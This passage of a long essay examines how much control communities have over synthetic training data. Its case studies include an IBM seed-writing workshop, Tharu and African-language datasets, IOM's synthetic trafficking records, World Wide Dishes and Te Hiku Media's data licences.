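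A veto is also limited because members can use it to block a bad scene but not to make the carmaker add a missing one. The Philadelphia residents could delay the city's plans and propose their own, and a community that wants control over its data needs both powers.

People also need to know what they can ask for. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers mostly asked for small playgrounds, probably because no one had told them that free health insurance was possible. Wheelchair users who compare two image generators might similarly not know that a driving simulator would give them more control. Arnstein thought partnerships worked best when citizens could hire and fire their own technical experts. That seems at least as important here, because otherwise the carmaker's engineers would explain the choices to the people who are supposed to check them.

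A group that controls every step of generating the data may still not control how the car behaves. A carmaker could accept the dataset and then leave it out of training, much as city councils kept the final say over Model Cities plans, whatever residents had negotiated. To prevent this, the group would need authority over what the data contains and a promise about how the company will use it.

### Unpaid work and participation-washing

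Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against participation-washing, or consulting people to gain legitimacy without changing who makes the decisions. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who use Google Maps, for example, do unpaid work, often without realising it, by supplying the movement data for its traffic predictions. Short consultations can become a performance that experts stage and then ignore. Participation as justice requires a long relationship that benefits both sides, which Sloane and colleagues consider very difficult in a company that needs its products to spread quickly to new markets.

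Synthetic data makes participation-washing easier. A company could ask ten people for seed examples, generate ten million records from them and advertise the result as community-made. The word "community" can also refer to people other than those the data is meant to serve. *PromptGuard* (Nguyen, Vu and Dao, 2025) proposes a method to protect groups such as LGBTQ+ people and single parents from harmful generated text. It describes its ethical data as community-sourced but plans to take it from repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code, whose contributors need not belong to those groups. A quick test of such claims is to ask what the people in question could have stopped.

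Pay is a separate problem. Sloane and colleagues recommend asking people for consent, letting them opt out and compensating those who take part. Paying the forty wheelchair users $20 an hour for their combined 167 hours of checking would cost about $3,300, which is trivial for a carmaker but a lot for a local charity. Some residents in Arnstein's day were already demanding fees for research interviews, and one complained that the surveyor earned $3 an hour while "my washing doesn't get done that day".

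But paying people does not give them power, and Arnstein notes that some officials hired poor people in order to co-opt them. Generating synthetic data also weakens the group's bargaining position, because once the carmaker has 200 good seeds, it can make as many new scenes as it likes without the group. A single fee for the seeds would therefore be a bad deal unless members could also limit later use, and whether they could depends on who owns the seeds.

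### Whether central decisions cause the harm

Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, offers the best reason to prefer group decisions to individual consent. She argues that companies collect data about one person mainly to learn about others who share some of that person's features. Data therefore creates "horizontal" relations between people as well as a "vertical" relation between each person and the collector. If one power-chair user lets a company film her, a detector trained on the footage may affect every other power-chair user, including those who refused to be filmed. Viljoen argues that individual rights cannot represent interests that exist only at the level of a population.

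Synthetic data makes the point clearer, because a generated record may have no individual who could consent to its use, yet it affects everyone it resembles. But if Viljoen is right, the forty members can't claim sole authority either. Their data would also affect wheelchair users in other cities, people pushing prams and drivers whose cars brake more often. She wants democratic institutions to weigh these interests against one another. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues similarly insist in *Power to the People?* (2022) that participation run by private bodies cannot replace democratic politics.

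Centralised decisions can cause harm when whoever makes them does not have to answer to those affected, but they can also help. A single national rule on how reliably cars must detect wheelchairs would probably protect people better than forty local datasets. The group's data would be most useful as part of a wider public process, for example as evidence to the regulator who writes the rule.

### What the teacher model adds

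A seed specifies only part of a scene. If a member writes that a woman crosses a street at dusk, pushing herself backwards with her feet, the generator still has to fill in the chair, her posture, her age and the street. It bases these details on training data made mostly by outsiders. If that data contains mainly hospital wheelchairs, most of the variants will show them too. The generator may even turn the woman round to face the way she is going, because its training data contains very few examples of people moving backwards.

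The practitioners Kapania and colleagues interviewed also struggled with this, and a group of volunteers would presumably find it harder. This objection counts against the premise that a group can generate data about itself, because much of that data reflects how the teacher model represents the group.

Community members could generate data in rounds. In each round, they would reject inaccurate scenes and write new seeds to add what is missing, such as assistance dogs or oxygen tanks. If retrained models drift towards the knowledge of whoever checks their output, as Yi and colleagues predict, a community may gain more from controlling the checks than from writing the prompts.

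Community members could also use a simulator. They could have their own wheelchairs scanned and set the speed and direction themselves, so a teacher model would have much less to generate, though the simulator's designer would still decide what users can vary. This works for wheelchairs because most of what matters to a braking system is physical. A community that wanted to generate conversations in its own dialect would have no such alternative and would depend much more on a model that may have learned the dialect from a few outsiders' transcripts.

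Neither approach removes the need for road tests with real wheelchairs, because members know how they move but may not know how their chairs appear on a car's radar.

### Who speaks for the group

Arnstein warned that neither the powerless nor the powerful are a uniform group. In most Model Cities programmes, participating residents came disproportionately from the upwardly mobile working class and were unlikely to speak for the unemployed or the young. Birhane and colleagues add that invitations to participate often miss the worst-off, who may lack the time or the right contacts, and that the word "community" can hide differences in power.

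Suppose four of the forty wheelchair users have power chairs. A panel of seven drawn at random would have about a 45 per cent chance of including none of them. Reserving seats for them would fix that, but members may also disagree about the goal. Some may want cars to recognise a wheelchair and give its user more time to cross, while others may not want any machine recording that they are disabled.

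Giving each faction a veto soon becomes unworkable. If five factions each independently approve 90 per cent of scenes, only 59 per cent of scenes pass. Keeping only what nearly everyone accepts also has a drawback, because it excludes contested principles. When Anthropic polled about 1,000 Americans on principles for a chatbot, it kept those with wide agreement and dropped more controversial ones, such as whether to put individual or collective good first. The company thus decided how to handle disagreement, which was arguably the most political decision in the exercise.

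A defender of the proposal can reply that a carmaker's staff represent wheelchair users even less well. A group also doesn't need to agree on everything. Generating data is easy enough that members can make two labeled versions of a disputed part of the dataset, so that anyone who uses the data has to choose openly between them. This works for disputes about depiction, but not for a dispute about whether the system should exist, because one side has to lose.

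Someone also has to communicate the group's decisions to the engineers. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) studies the brokers who do this and how they manage unequal power between data scientists and the people affected. If the carmaker hires the broker, members have reason to wonder whether the broker would take their side in a dispute.

### Indigenous data sovereignty

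Whitney and Norman's main model for group control is Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about themselves, their lands and their knowledge. It developed partly in response to the open data movement, whose supporters want researchers to share as much data as possible. Its best-known statement is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). According to the University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data*, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance developed them with the involvement of Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network.

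Under the CARE principles, authority to control includes the right to determine how Indigenous peoples appear in data. This fits synthetic data better than most privacy law does. A privacy regulator usually asks whether a record identifies someone, so an invented Māori patient may fall outside the law. Under CARE, Māori people have an interest in how the data portrays her even though she is invented. The University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* explains that, under the responsibility principle, those who work with the data should also share how they use it to support self-determination and collective benefit.

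Other groups cannot simply borrow this model. Many Indigenous peoples have governing bodies and recognised collective rights, and some have treaties, so there is often an institution with a good claim to speak for them. Wheelchair users, by contrast, live in every country and belong to every class, and most have never voted for anyone to represent them as wheelchair users. The CARE principles also set out what a community could claim but not how to enforce it. They bind a company only if it has agreed to follow them or if a law or contract requires it to.

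### How much a community can change a general-purpose model

The wheelchair users are dealing with one product and one danger. They would have far less influence over a general-purpose foundation model. Their 20,000 images would make up 10 per cent of a 200,000-image set for adapting a pedestrian detector, but only 0.0004 per cent of a training set of 5 billion.

Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that foundation models have a "participatory ceiling". They reviewed how developers seek outside input, including ratings of answers, public votes on rules and red-teaming. Most of it amounted to consultation or slightly more, and participants had hardly any say over whether a company built a model or what people used it for. This is partly because companies have little incentive to share control. But Suresh and colleagues think the ceiling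 would remain even if a university or a government ran the model, because people building a model for everyone are removed from any particular setting. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of a tutoring program in her own classroom, but much less about whether a chatbot should value respect over clarity.

They propose two layers above the foundation. In the "subfloor", organisations in one field, such as health care, build shared data, tests and rules. At the "surface", the people affected by a particular tool decide whether they want it. In one of their hypothetical cases, patients' groups pool recordings of different dialects to improve software that transcribes medical appointments, and each clinic's patients and staff then decide whether to allow its use in the consulting room.

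Participatory synthetic data fits best in these upper layers. Disabled people's organisations could keep a shared collection of street scenes, and each city could decide which systems to allow. The teacher model would still come from the foundation layer, where the same people have almost no influence. The ceiling therefore limits what they can change and also lowers the quality of what they can make.

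### Why firms might want the data

Whitney and Norman expect the spread of generated content to make companies interested in participatory synthetic data. This argument has a gap, because the community's data is also generated and so does not fix a shortage of human-made data. The community adds its seeds and its judgments about which outputs are right. Firms need such judgments, as the research on outside checks showed, but they can often get them from paid annotators or their own users without giving anyone a veto.

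Whitney and Norman themselves cite interviews by Groves and colleagues, which found that the profit motive and worries about exploitation were significant barriers to participation in commercial AI laboratories. Suresh and colleagues add that large organisations avoid risk, and that working with advocacy groups exposes these organisations to public criticism. They also think a firm has less reason to work with affected people when the law doesn't hold it liable for harming those people.

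This suggests that firms' interest will vary a good deal. A carmaker whose car hits a wheelchair user may face a lawsuit, a recall and bad publicity, so it has a strong reason to want data from people who know how wheelchairs move. A company whose chatbot stereotypes wheelchair users faces much milder consequences. Participation in data is still rare, and much of it is experimental. Britain's Open Data Institute (ODI) describes many promising British projects but agrees with research that found participation to be marginal.

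### The right to refuse

Data that represents a group well can also improve systems that its members don't want used on them. A detector that recognises wheelchair users well enough for a car to brake for them could also help a city's cameras log where they go, or help an insurer look for claimants who stand up and walk. Birhane and colleagues make the same point about computer vision that targets refugees, which harms them however accurate it is.

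The argument for communities generating their own data is strongest if the right to generate data includes the right not to. Birhane and colleagues count refusal and silent protest as forms of participation. They describe Māori speakers who recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, then kept the recordings from companies because they did not want people with no connection to the language to shape its future.

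A group's refusal to supply data has less force when a company can easily generate a substitute. A company would find it hard to replace 300 hours of fluent speech in a language with few speakers, but a carmaker can generate its own data if the wheelchair users refuse. Jacobsen's worry about missing faces applies here, since the company can include the group without its cooperation. Refusal will therefore have force mainly when the group's data is clearly better than the substitute, or when a regulator or the public would penalise the company for going ahead without the group's data.

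Refusing to use a system is more effective than refusing to provide data for it. Suresh and colleagues want people to be able to refuse systems at the surface layer, where a clinic or a city decides what to use. A city council that bans the tracking cameras protects wheelchair users regardless of what data the cameras were trained on.

The group could also keep its scenes out of training and use them to test detectors. Members could run several carmakers' detectors on the 20,000 images and publish how often each one missed a wheelchair. A good score would not prove a car safe, because the generated scenes might lack the conditions that make a detector fail on a real street. But a carmaker would find it hard to explain why its detector missed someone in plain view, and the group could produce that evidence without giving the company anything to train on. The group would need access to the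 software, which carmakers would probably not offer unless a regulator required it.

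## What trials of community involvement have shown

Participants in real projects have mostly had much less control than the invented wheelchair users would have, and practitioners do not seem to expect more. The people Kapania and colleagues interviewed suggested increasing participation through consultation, in which experts or community members would comment on uses, test results and important decisions, but the developer would still decide.

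### Seeds written by IBM employees

In a trial at IBM, researchers used a method similar to the one Whitney and Norman propose, but with a different kind of participant. *Collaborative Co-Design Practices for Supporting Synthetic Data Generation in Large Language Models* (Candello, Horesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a project to train "mitigators", small models that rewrite another model's biased or harmful answers. A mitigator learns from examples that contain a question, a bad answer and a better one. The team could not find a suitable collection of examples, so it decided to generate one and asked colleagues to write the seed examples.

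Twenty employees in Brazil, the United States, Britain and Switzerland met online in four groups, for two one-hour sessions held a week apart. Four were moderators, and most of the others were research scientists or software engineers, though their backgrounds included political theory, psycholinguistics and the history of science.

In the first session, the groups wrote questions using a list of six topics, such as health and finance, and 21 types of question, such as requests for advice. They could also suggest their own topics and types. They wrote 94 questions, and the researchers chose 33 to put into prompts. In the second session, the organisers gave each group a value (fairness, safety, productivity or explainability) and ten prompts that a model had generated from the first session's questions. Participants wrote an answer that violated the value, explained what was wrong with it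 and wrote a better one. They could use a language model to help. The groups produced 40 pairs of answers, 11 of them from the fairness group.

Candello and colleagues then checked the fairness data that a model generated from these seeds. They kept 58,295 of 66,609 questions (87.5 per cent) and 11,138 of 33,409 responses (33.3 per cent). On average, each of the 33 chosen questions led to nearly 1,800 accepted questions, and each of the fairness group's 11 pairs led to about 1,000 accepted responses. With so few seeds, one person's habits can affect a large part of the dataset.

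Several patterns in the seeds did carry over to the generated data. Participants nearly always wrote ordinary questions and seldom wrote instructions such as "Describe a fair way to split a bill", and the model did the same. The bad answers in the seeds were under 100 tokens, and most of the generated ones were under 150. The generated questions also covered the topics about as evenly as the seeds did. But instructions made up about 6 per cent of the 94 seeds and only 2.5 per cent of the generated questions. The choice of 33 seeds may explain some of that drop, but one would also expect a drop from a model that favours common patterns.

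These measures mostly concern the form of the data and give much less evidence of whether the model learned the participants' idea of fairness. In both generated examples that the researchers print, the offensive answer is fluent and the improved one rambles.

The discussions produced ideas that a lone writer might have missed. For example, while writing health questions, participants noticed that a medicine could be legal in one country and illegal in another, which led to the idea of making country and medicine names interchangeable. However, Candello and colleagues report no comparison with seeds written without a workshop, so one researcher working alone might have obtained similar acceptance rates.

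The researchers kept control throughout, setting the four values, selecting the seeds and designing the checks. One participant found it hard to correct only one kind of fault in an answer that had several, and others wanted to work with more than one value. The researchers acknowledge that disagreements between participants may not appear in the final data.

They also warn that a model may suit its users poorly if they differ from the participants. IBM's employees are not an affected community. Some may belong to groups that biased answers harm, but the company did not recruit them to represent those groups, and they were helping to make data for their own employer.

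### Speakers who correct a model's language

Speakers of a language with little text online have a stronger position than IBM's employees, because they know something the teacher model does not. A developer who cannot read the language also cannot easily tell whether the output is any good.

About 1.7 million people in Nepal and India speak Tharu, an Indigenous language that language models tend to treat as a strange form of Hindi. In *TharuChat*, Panth and Maiti (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate training data in Tharu. They gave the model grammar rules, children's stories and folk tales, then asked it to write questions and answers about subjects such as growing rice, obtaining citizenship papers and celebrating festivals. Native speakers checked the results and rewrote sentences that were obviously wrong. Gemini often put Tharu words into Hindi grammar, and it sometimes mixed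 two dialects in one sentence.

The finished dataset has 3,955 question-answer pairs. Panth and Maiti used up to 3,116 of them to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on a single processor, of a kind anyone can use online for free or at low cost. They measured the model's perplexity on another 390 pairs.

| Training pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 | over 88 |
| 779 | 6.42 |
| 1,558 | 4.33 |
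| 2,337 | 3.40 |
| 3,116 | 2.88 |

The first 779 pairs produced most of the improvement. The researchers call the later improvement linear, but successive batches of the same size reduced perplexity by 2.09, 0.93 and 0.52.

The test pairs seem to come from the same dataset as the training pairs. If so, the scores show that the model learned to predict Gemini's Tharu as corrected by the speakers, which is not quite the same as learning Tharu. Panth and Maiti acknowledge that some Hindi and Awadhi influence remains. They did not compare the dataset with one that speakers had written from scratch, although this would be feasible at this scale. If a speaker needed ten minutes per pair, writing 3,116 pairs would take about 520 hours, or 13 weeks of full-time work.

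About 70 per cent of the data is in the Rana dialect, because the available folk tales were in Rana. About 20 per cent is in Dangaura, and the rest is in other dialects. Someone who asks a question in Dangaura may therefore get an answer in Rana. The speakers could correct individual sentences, but the available folk tales largely determined which dialect would dominate, and the two researchers decided to accept the imbalance.

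### Speakers who judge the output

A larger project, described in *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues, 2025), aimed to improve software that transcribes speech. The researchers worked at Dimagi, a technology company, and CLEAR Global, an organisation with a large network of volunteer linguists. A language model generated short sentences in an African language, and linguists who spoke it rated how natural the sentences sounded. A second model converted the sentences to speech, and the researchers used this audio to train the transcription software.

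In eight of the ten languages tested, at least one language model scored above 5 out of 7 for readability. The researchers generated synthetic speech in three of these, Hausa, Dholuo and Chichewa. In Hausa, 250 hours of human speech plus 250 hours of synthetic speech gave about the same accuracy as 500 hours of human speech. Human recordings cost at least $100 to $150 an hour, and synthetic ones cost less than 1 per cent of that, excluding fixed costs such as developing the voice model. Replacing 250 hours would save about $25,000 or more before those fixed costs.

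The gains were smaller in the languages with the least usable human speech, Chichewa (34 hours) and Dholuo (19 hours). Adding twice as much synthetic speech as human speech removed about 6.5 per cent of the errors in Chichewa. In Dholuo, synthetic speech helped on some test data but not on the rest. These experiments added synthetic speech to a fixed amount of human speech, whereas the Hausa experiment kept the total constant, so the results are not strictly comparable. But they give little support to the hope that a community with almost no recordings can make up the shortfall with synthetic speech.

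DeRenzi and colleagues also found that speakers' approval can be unreliable. They asked ten native speakers of Kanuri to rate the same 400 sentences, a quarter of them from GPT-4o. Seven gave GPT-4o's sentences an average of 1.4 or less. The other three rated them above every other model's, two of them with averages of at least 6.6. The lead reviewer explained that GPT-4o's sentences were in good Hausa, a more widely spoken language of the same region, not Kanuri.

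The main study used only two or three raters for most languages. Two raters drawn at random from the ten would have had a 53 per cent chance of including at least one of the three who preferred the Hausa sentences. The researchers recommend training raters better and checking early whether they agree. A community that approves its own data would need to do the same.

The linguists had some influence. Their ratings determined which language model wrote the sentences, and low scores for Kanuri and Kinande ruled out generating speech in those languages. But the researchers wrote the instructions, set the passing score and chose the three languages.

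#### Indian languages

Speakers had a similar role in *BhashaKritika* (2025), which generated far more text, about 540 billion tokens in Indian languages. The project used human ratings to choose a teacher model for each language. According to the paper, the raters did not know which model had written each sample, so they could not favour a company. Speakers therefore influenced a choice that developers often make by convenience, but they could not reject all the candidates or decide what the chosen model would write about.

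Native speakers had less influence on a Microsoft project covering 13 Indian languages and English. *UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 9.5 million examples. About three quarters are reasoning exercises, mostly translated from English. A teacher model wrote most of the rest from Wikipedia articles in each language, including 26,800 items on subjects such as festivals, food and architecture.

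The researchers trained two models on this data and compared them with versions trained on three earlier collections, which relied on translation or combined it with generated and crowdsourced text. The *UPDESH* version of one model did best on seven of twelve tasks, and that of the other did best on eight. The largest gains were in writing and translation. Chitale and colleagues conclude from further tests that generating data from local sources was essential. These results are good evidence against relying on translation alone. But the earlier collections differed in many ways, and none consisted of the same tasks written by speakers, so the results do not show whether synthetic text can match human-made text.

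An outside agency recruited native speakers to rate 2,000 of the generated items in five languages. Only 27 of about 10,000 ratings were the lowest possible score. GPT-4o also rated the items, and its ratings matched the speakers' less often on whether the language sounded plausible than on whether the content was toxic. The speakers' ratings measured the quality of data the company had already generated, while automatic filters determined what was discarded.

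Those filters caught the teacher model frequently writing Bengali when it had to translate into Assamese. It replaced a smaller language with a larger neighbour, as Gemini did when it drifted into Hindi and GPT-4o did when it wrote Hausa. *Large Multimodal Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a survey, cites a similar problem with Sámi, where models trained without community oversight wrote text that looked valid to outsiders but was nonsense to speakers. It adds that synthetic data projects rarely follow the CARE principles, which require respect for Indigenous communities' authority over their data, and recommends formal agreements before anyone uses the results.

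Native speakers may have more bargaining power than they have used so far. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), from NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, describes a synthetic dataset in 22 Indian languages and a set of tests that native speakers helped validate. The developers say that translation cannot supply knowledge specific to India, and they call native speakers "the scarcest and most valuable input" for producing original material. If they are right, speakers could ask for a say in the project as well as a fee.

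#### Recording instead of generating

In Canada, speakers of three Indigenous languages had more control over a project that trained its models on human recordings. *Developing multilingual speech synthesis system for Ojibwe, Mi'kmaq, and Maliseet* (2025) describes how researchers built software that reads text aloud in these languages. Most fluent speakers are elderly, and Maliseet has only about 790 speakers. Speakers recorded themselves at home, worked at their own pace and could repeat a sentence if they made a mistake. Community members also chose texts that represented their own dialect and way of writing.

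The software generates speech, but nobody had to correct a model's Maliseet first. Maliseet has so few speakers that making recordings may be a better use of their time than marking a model's mistakes. Tharu has far more, so a Tharu project could more easily try both.

### The records of trafficking survivors

The International Organization for Migration (IOM), a United Nations agency, has used synthetic data to publish information about people who would be in danger if they were identified. It combines its own records on human trafficking with those of several charities. Researchers and governments want this information, but a trafficker who recognised a survivor in it might try to find her.

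The agency previously used k-anonymisation, which removes a record if fewer than k people share its combination of attributes. For instance, if k is 10 and only three records describe women in their forties from one country who were forced to work on fishing boats, all three are removed. The method therefore hid the people whose experiences were most unusual. *Towards synthetic data justice for development* (Ravn, 2025) reports that it removed 40 per cent of the cases.

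Microsoft began working with the agency on an alternative in July 2019. *Design of a Privacy-Preserving Data Platform for Collaboration Against Human Trafficking* (2020) explains the method, which generates artificial records under two rules. A long combination of attributes can appear only if it is not rare in the original data, because a rare combination might identify someone. A short combination can appear only if it is common in the original data, so that the artificial records preserve the data's main patterns. The first release, in 2021, represented more than 156,000 people across 189 countries and territories. Releases since December 2022 have also used differential privacy. According to Ravn, Microsoft's researchers never had access to the original records.

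The 2025 release turns the records of 222,852 survivors into 257,969 rows, about 16 per cent more. No row describes a real person, and the method has to invent some combinations of attributes to protect privacy. Ravn gives an example from the public dashboard, which lets users compare the synthetic data with a separate table of protected totals. For survivors aged 39 to 47 whose trafficking lasted 13 to 24 months, the table shows 795 people and the synthetic data only 524, so counting the synthetic rows would underestimate this group by about a third.

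The data has allowed research that k-anonymisation prevented. IOM says the data includes victims' backgrounds, the kinds of exploitation they suffered and how traffickers controlled them. Staff told Ravn that colleagues use it in project proposals and in talks with governments that ask how to measure the problem. One staff member was not authorised to describe specific cases, so the effect on policy is hard to judge.

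#### Whether survivors had a say

Survivors could withdraw their records from at least two of the charities that supplied the data, A21 and Polaris. But they could not recall copies that other people had already downloaded. Withdrawing a record would also barely change the next release, because differential privacy protects survivors by limiting the effect of any one person's data.

Ravn found no survivors' perspectives documented in the public material on the project, though the charities involved do campaign on survivors' behalf. The study also relied on interviews with three practitioners who worked on the datasets, but no survivors, so someone may have consulted survivors without recording it. In a statement reprinted by AMES News, the agency said it was committed to ensuring that survivors' voices are "heard and protected", but there is much more evidence that the project protected survivors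 than that it heard them.

A small, paid panel of survivors could have decided, for instance, whether the public needed to know how traffickers controlled their victims, or who should be able to download the data, even though a charity might reasonably hesitate to ask traumatised people to attend such meetings.

Ravn warns of "synthetic-washing", in which faith in the safety and privacy of synthetic data hides the unequal power behind a project. In this case, a large technology company designed the method, and the agency and charities supplied the records. Policies based on the data may still affect survivors as a group. For example, if a government used the ages in the data to plan shelters, it would not count people who never reached a charity. One practitioner thought that those in the worst conditions were the least likely to get help.

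The term covers cases that diversity-washing and participation-washing miss, because a project can protect individuals' privacy without making any claim about representation or consultation. Ravn does not show that this project misled people about privacy or harmed a survivor. The agency also publishes warnings about bias and a measure of how well the synthetic counts match the protected ones, so the charge is less persuasive here than it would be against a project that hid its errors.

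### What members of the British public asked for

*Discussing Data*, by Nollett, Lugg-Widger and colleagues, describes a 2024 consultation in which British researchers asked members of the public about synthetic versions of health and administrative records. The consultation concerned low-fidelity data, which keeps the columns of the original dataset and the spread of values in each one but leaves out most relationships between columns. Researchers can use such data to practise writing code while they wait for access to real records, but not to find out, for example, whether smokers are more likely to have asthma.

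The researchers received 138 applications, invited 44 people and paid them £25 an hour. The project had four stages, each a two-hour online workshop. Thirty-seven people attended at least one stage, and 24 attended the last. If everyone claimed payment for every workshop they attended, the fees came to about £6,450. The group was ethnically diverse, but three quarters of those invited had been through higher education. Two other members of the public helped to run the project, and the team renamed it from "DELIMIT" to "Discussing Data" at their suggestion.

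Some participants first asked why anyone needed synthetic data, and whether data owners could instead provide real records faster or remove people's names. Many disliked the word "synthetic" because it suggested something bogus, but could not agree on a replacement. They wanted data owners to explain what each dataset was for, and they wanted people as well as software to check it for privacy risks.

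Most also opposed unrestricted downloads of the data. They worried about insurance companies, hackers and journalists with an agenda, as well as honest researchers who might mistake the data for real evidence. They preferred a simple system in which users register, state their purpose and agree to limits on how they use the data and how long they keep it.

The researchers drafted 11 recommendations from these discussions. At the last workshop, participants suggested removing two and adding one, that data owners should work with the public to make information accessible to people with different needs. Cardiff University's *Making Synthetic Data Work for Everyone* lists the resulting ten recommendations for data owners.

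Participants changed the advice, but Nollett and colleagues do not report that any data owner changed its practice as a result. The researchers expect cost and the lack of common standards to be obstacles. NHS England and other organisations were already releasing synthetic datasets, and the participants had no power to stop them.

The recommendations may still influence formal rules. According to DARE UK's *UK Synthetic Data Community Group (Synthetic Data Working Group)*, a network of researchers, data owners and members of the public is developing a governance framework for the secure systems in which researchers study sensitive records. The group also plans workshops. Two of its twelve co-chairs worked on the consultation. A third is the only member of the public among the co-chairs and could easily be outvoted.

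The British participants' views suggest what survivors might have raised if someone had consulted them about the trafficking data. The participants mostly rejected open access even for data that omits the relationships between columns, while the trafficking datasets preserve many of those relationships and are free to download. The participants also wanted data owners to stress that real policy decisions always use real data, while the migration agency publishes its datasets partly to inform policy. Differential privacy might have reassured the participants, and survivors might see more benefit in publicity, but the contrast is still a good reason to ask survivors directly.

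### A community dataset without generation

World Wide Dishes, a food dataset, illustrates how much work it takes to build a dataset with communities and without a generator. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a response to datasets collected from the web, which often blur cultural differences. One large dataset, for example, treats "pottage" as a single dish found in eight African countries, although each country makes it with different ingredients.

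The project began in October 2023, and by the end of April 2024 it had collected 765 dishes associated with 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. It relied on 12 organisers and more than 170 other people. The organisers and some of the others served as "community ambassadors", who recruited and helped contributors in their own regions. The form asked for photographs that were not AI-generated, and the team used the results to test AI models for bias.

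Communities influenced what the dataset recorded. In early discussions, they suggested details that the organisers would not have thought to ask for, such as the time of day people eat a dish and the utensils they use. Ambassadors pointed out that the website had to work on slow mobile connections and that contributors would not understand the university's long consent form, so the team wrote a shorter one. One ambassador noticed that the Hausa, one of Nigeria's three largest ethnic groups, had contributed few dishes, and asked a Hausa acquaintance to spread the word.

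Much of the work does not appear in the finished data. Contributors telephoned their mothers and grandmothers to ask about recipes. Ambassadors held regular office hours and sometimes filled in the form for people without a usable internet connection. The team had to check whether it could legally publish each photograph. It deleted submissions whose origin it could not establish, and Hall and colleagues regret that this erased valuable cultural knowledge. The team ended up with 372 images, only 71 of which contributors had uploaded themselves.

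The project had no money to pay contributors, so some ambassadors were selective about which friends and relatives they asked to work for nothing. If each dish took two hours of work in total, paying $20 an hour would have cost $40 a dish, or $30,600 for the whole collection, not counting the organisers' time. At the rental prices used earlier, $40 would pay for about two million rephrased web pages in FinePhrase.

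But rephrasing could not have produced some of these entries, because the information was not online. A Cameroonian contributor found little accurate information on the web about some of the dishes they had grown up eating, so they asked relatives. A teacher model trained on the same web could only have produced guesses. The project also needed only hundreds of entries, because a test can be useful even when it is far too small to train a large model.

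Even a community-built dataset can depend on very few people. Four contributors supplied 85 Algerian dishes, and one person supplied all 33 from the Philippines. Hall and colleagues did not try to judge which version of a dish was authentic. This avoided some disputes but meant one family's cooking could represent a whole country's.

### How much participants could decide

None of these projects gave an affected community the final decision over synthetic data. Participants wrote seeds, corrected sentences and rated samples, but someone else decided what to generate and release. World Wide Dishes came closest to community control because many of its organisers belonged to the contributing communities, but its data was not synthetic.

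Published research may give too pessimistic a picture, because a community that generates data for its own use has little reason to write a paper about it. There is also still no direct evidence on the main practical question, whether giving people more control produces better synthetic data. No published trial compared data made under a community's control with data that a developer made from the same seeds and teacher model.

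The table places each project on the Ada Lovelace Institute's five levels, which run from informing people to empowering them.

| Project | What participants could do | Who kept control | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM workshop (Candello and colleagues) | Write seeds | IBM's researchers | Involve, but only employees |
| Tharu data (Panth and Maiti) | Correct and rewrite outputs | The two researchers | Involve |
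| African speech (DeRenzi and colleagues) | Rate samples, which determined the teacher model | Dimagi and CLEAR Global | Consult |
| *BhashaKritika* | Rate samples, which determined the teacher model | The developers | Consult |
| *UPDESH* (Chitale and colleagues) | Rate a sample of the finished data | Microsoft | Consult, at most |
| Tests in Indian languages (*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*) | Validate test questions | NVIDIA and AI4Bharat | Consult |
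| Trafficking datasets (Ravn) | Withdraw their records from some sources | The migration agency, its partner charities and Microsoft | Inform |
| British consultation (Nollett and colleagues) | Revise recommendations | Data owners | Collaborate on the advice, consult on the data |
| Ojibwe, Mi'kmaq and Maliseet speech (human recordings) | Choose texts and control their own recordings | Speakers for the recordings, researchers for the software | Collaborate |
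| World Wide Dishes (no generation; Hall and colleagues) | Change the form, contribute and review entries | Organisers, many from the communities | Collaborate |

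## Ownership of the seeds, the teacher model and the computers

In most of these projects, whoever owned the model, the computers or the finished data kept control. A community's decision binds a developer only if the developer would face a lawsuit for ignoring it or lose something, such as a contract or material it cannot get elsewhere. A community might gain this leverage by owning the teacher model, the computers, or the seeds and the data a model generates from them. It can also rely on the leverage of a public body that buys AI systems.

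### Licences for seeds and recordings

Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in the far north of New Zealand, probably has more control over its data than any other community group described so far. It belongs to five iwi (tribes), according to RNZ, the country's public broadcaster. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that its archive holds around 1,000 hours of speech, which the contributors still own. According to *IKTRACE* (2026), Te Hiku rejected companies' offers to buy its recordings.

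Te Hiku wrote its own licences, named after *kaitiakitanga*, which roughly means guardianship. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that anyone who wants to use Te Hiku's language tools through the Papa Reo API must first sign a binding agreement and promise not to use them for surveillance, tracking or building collections of Māori data. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* extends guardianship to models derived from the data. Its *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers a speech-recognition tool, prohibits using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models.

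These conditions therefore cover outputs, much as OpenAI's ban on training rival models does. Like that ban, they bind only people who have agreed to them. Te Hiku's position is strong mainly because it holds the recordings and decides who may use its tools. New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law to rely on, as Kukutai notes, and its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy.

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence was written for African datasets that a community wants to share. *NOODL* (Tarkowski, 2026) describes its two tiers. Users in countries that the World Bank does not class as high-income get terms much like those of an ordinary open licence, and must share adaptations on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must also provide a benefit that the dataset's owner chooses. Okorie and Omino, who wrote the licence, suggest money, joint work or access to computers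 in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (2025). A community with good recordings and no processors could therefore ask for processors in return.

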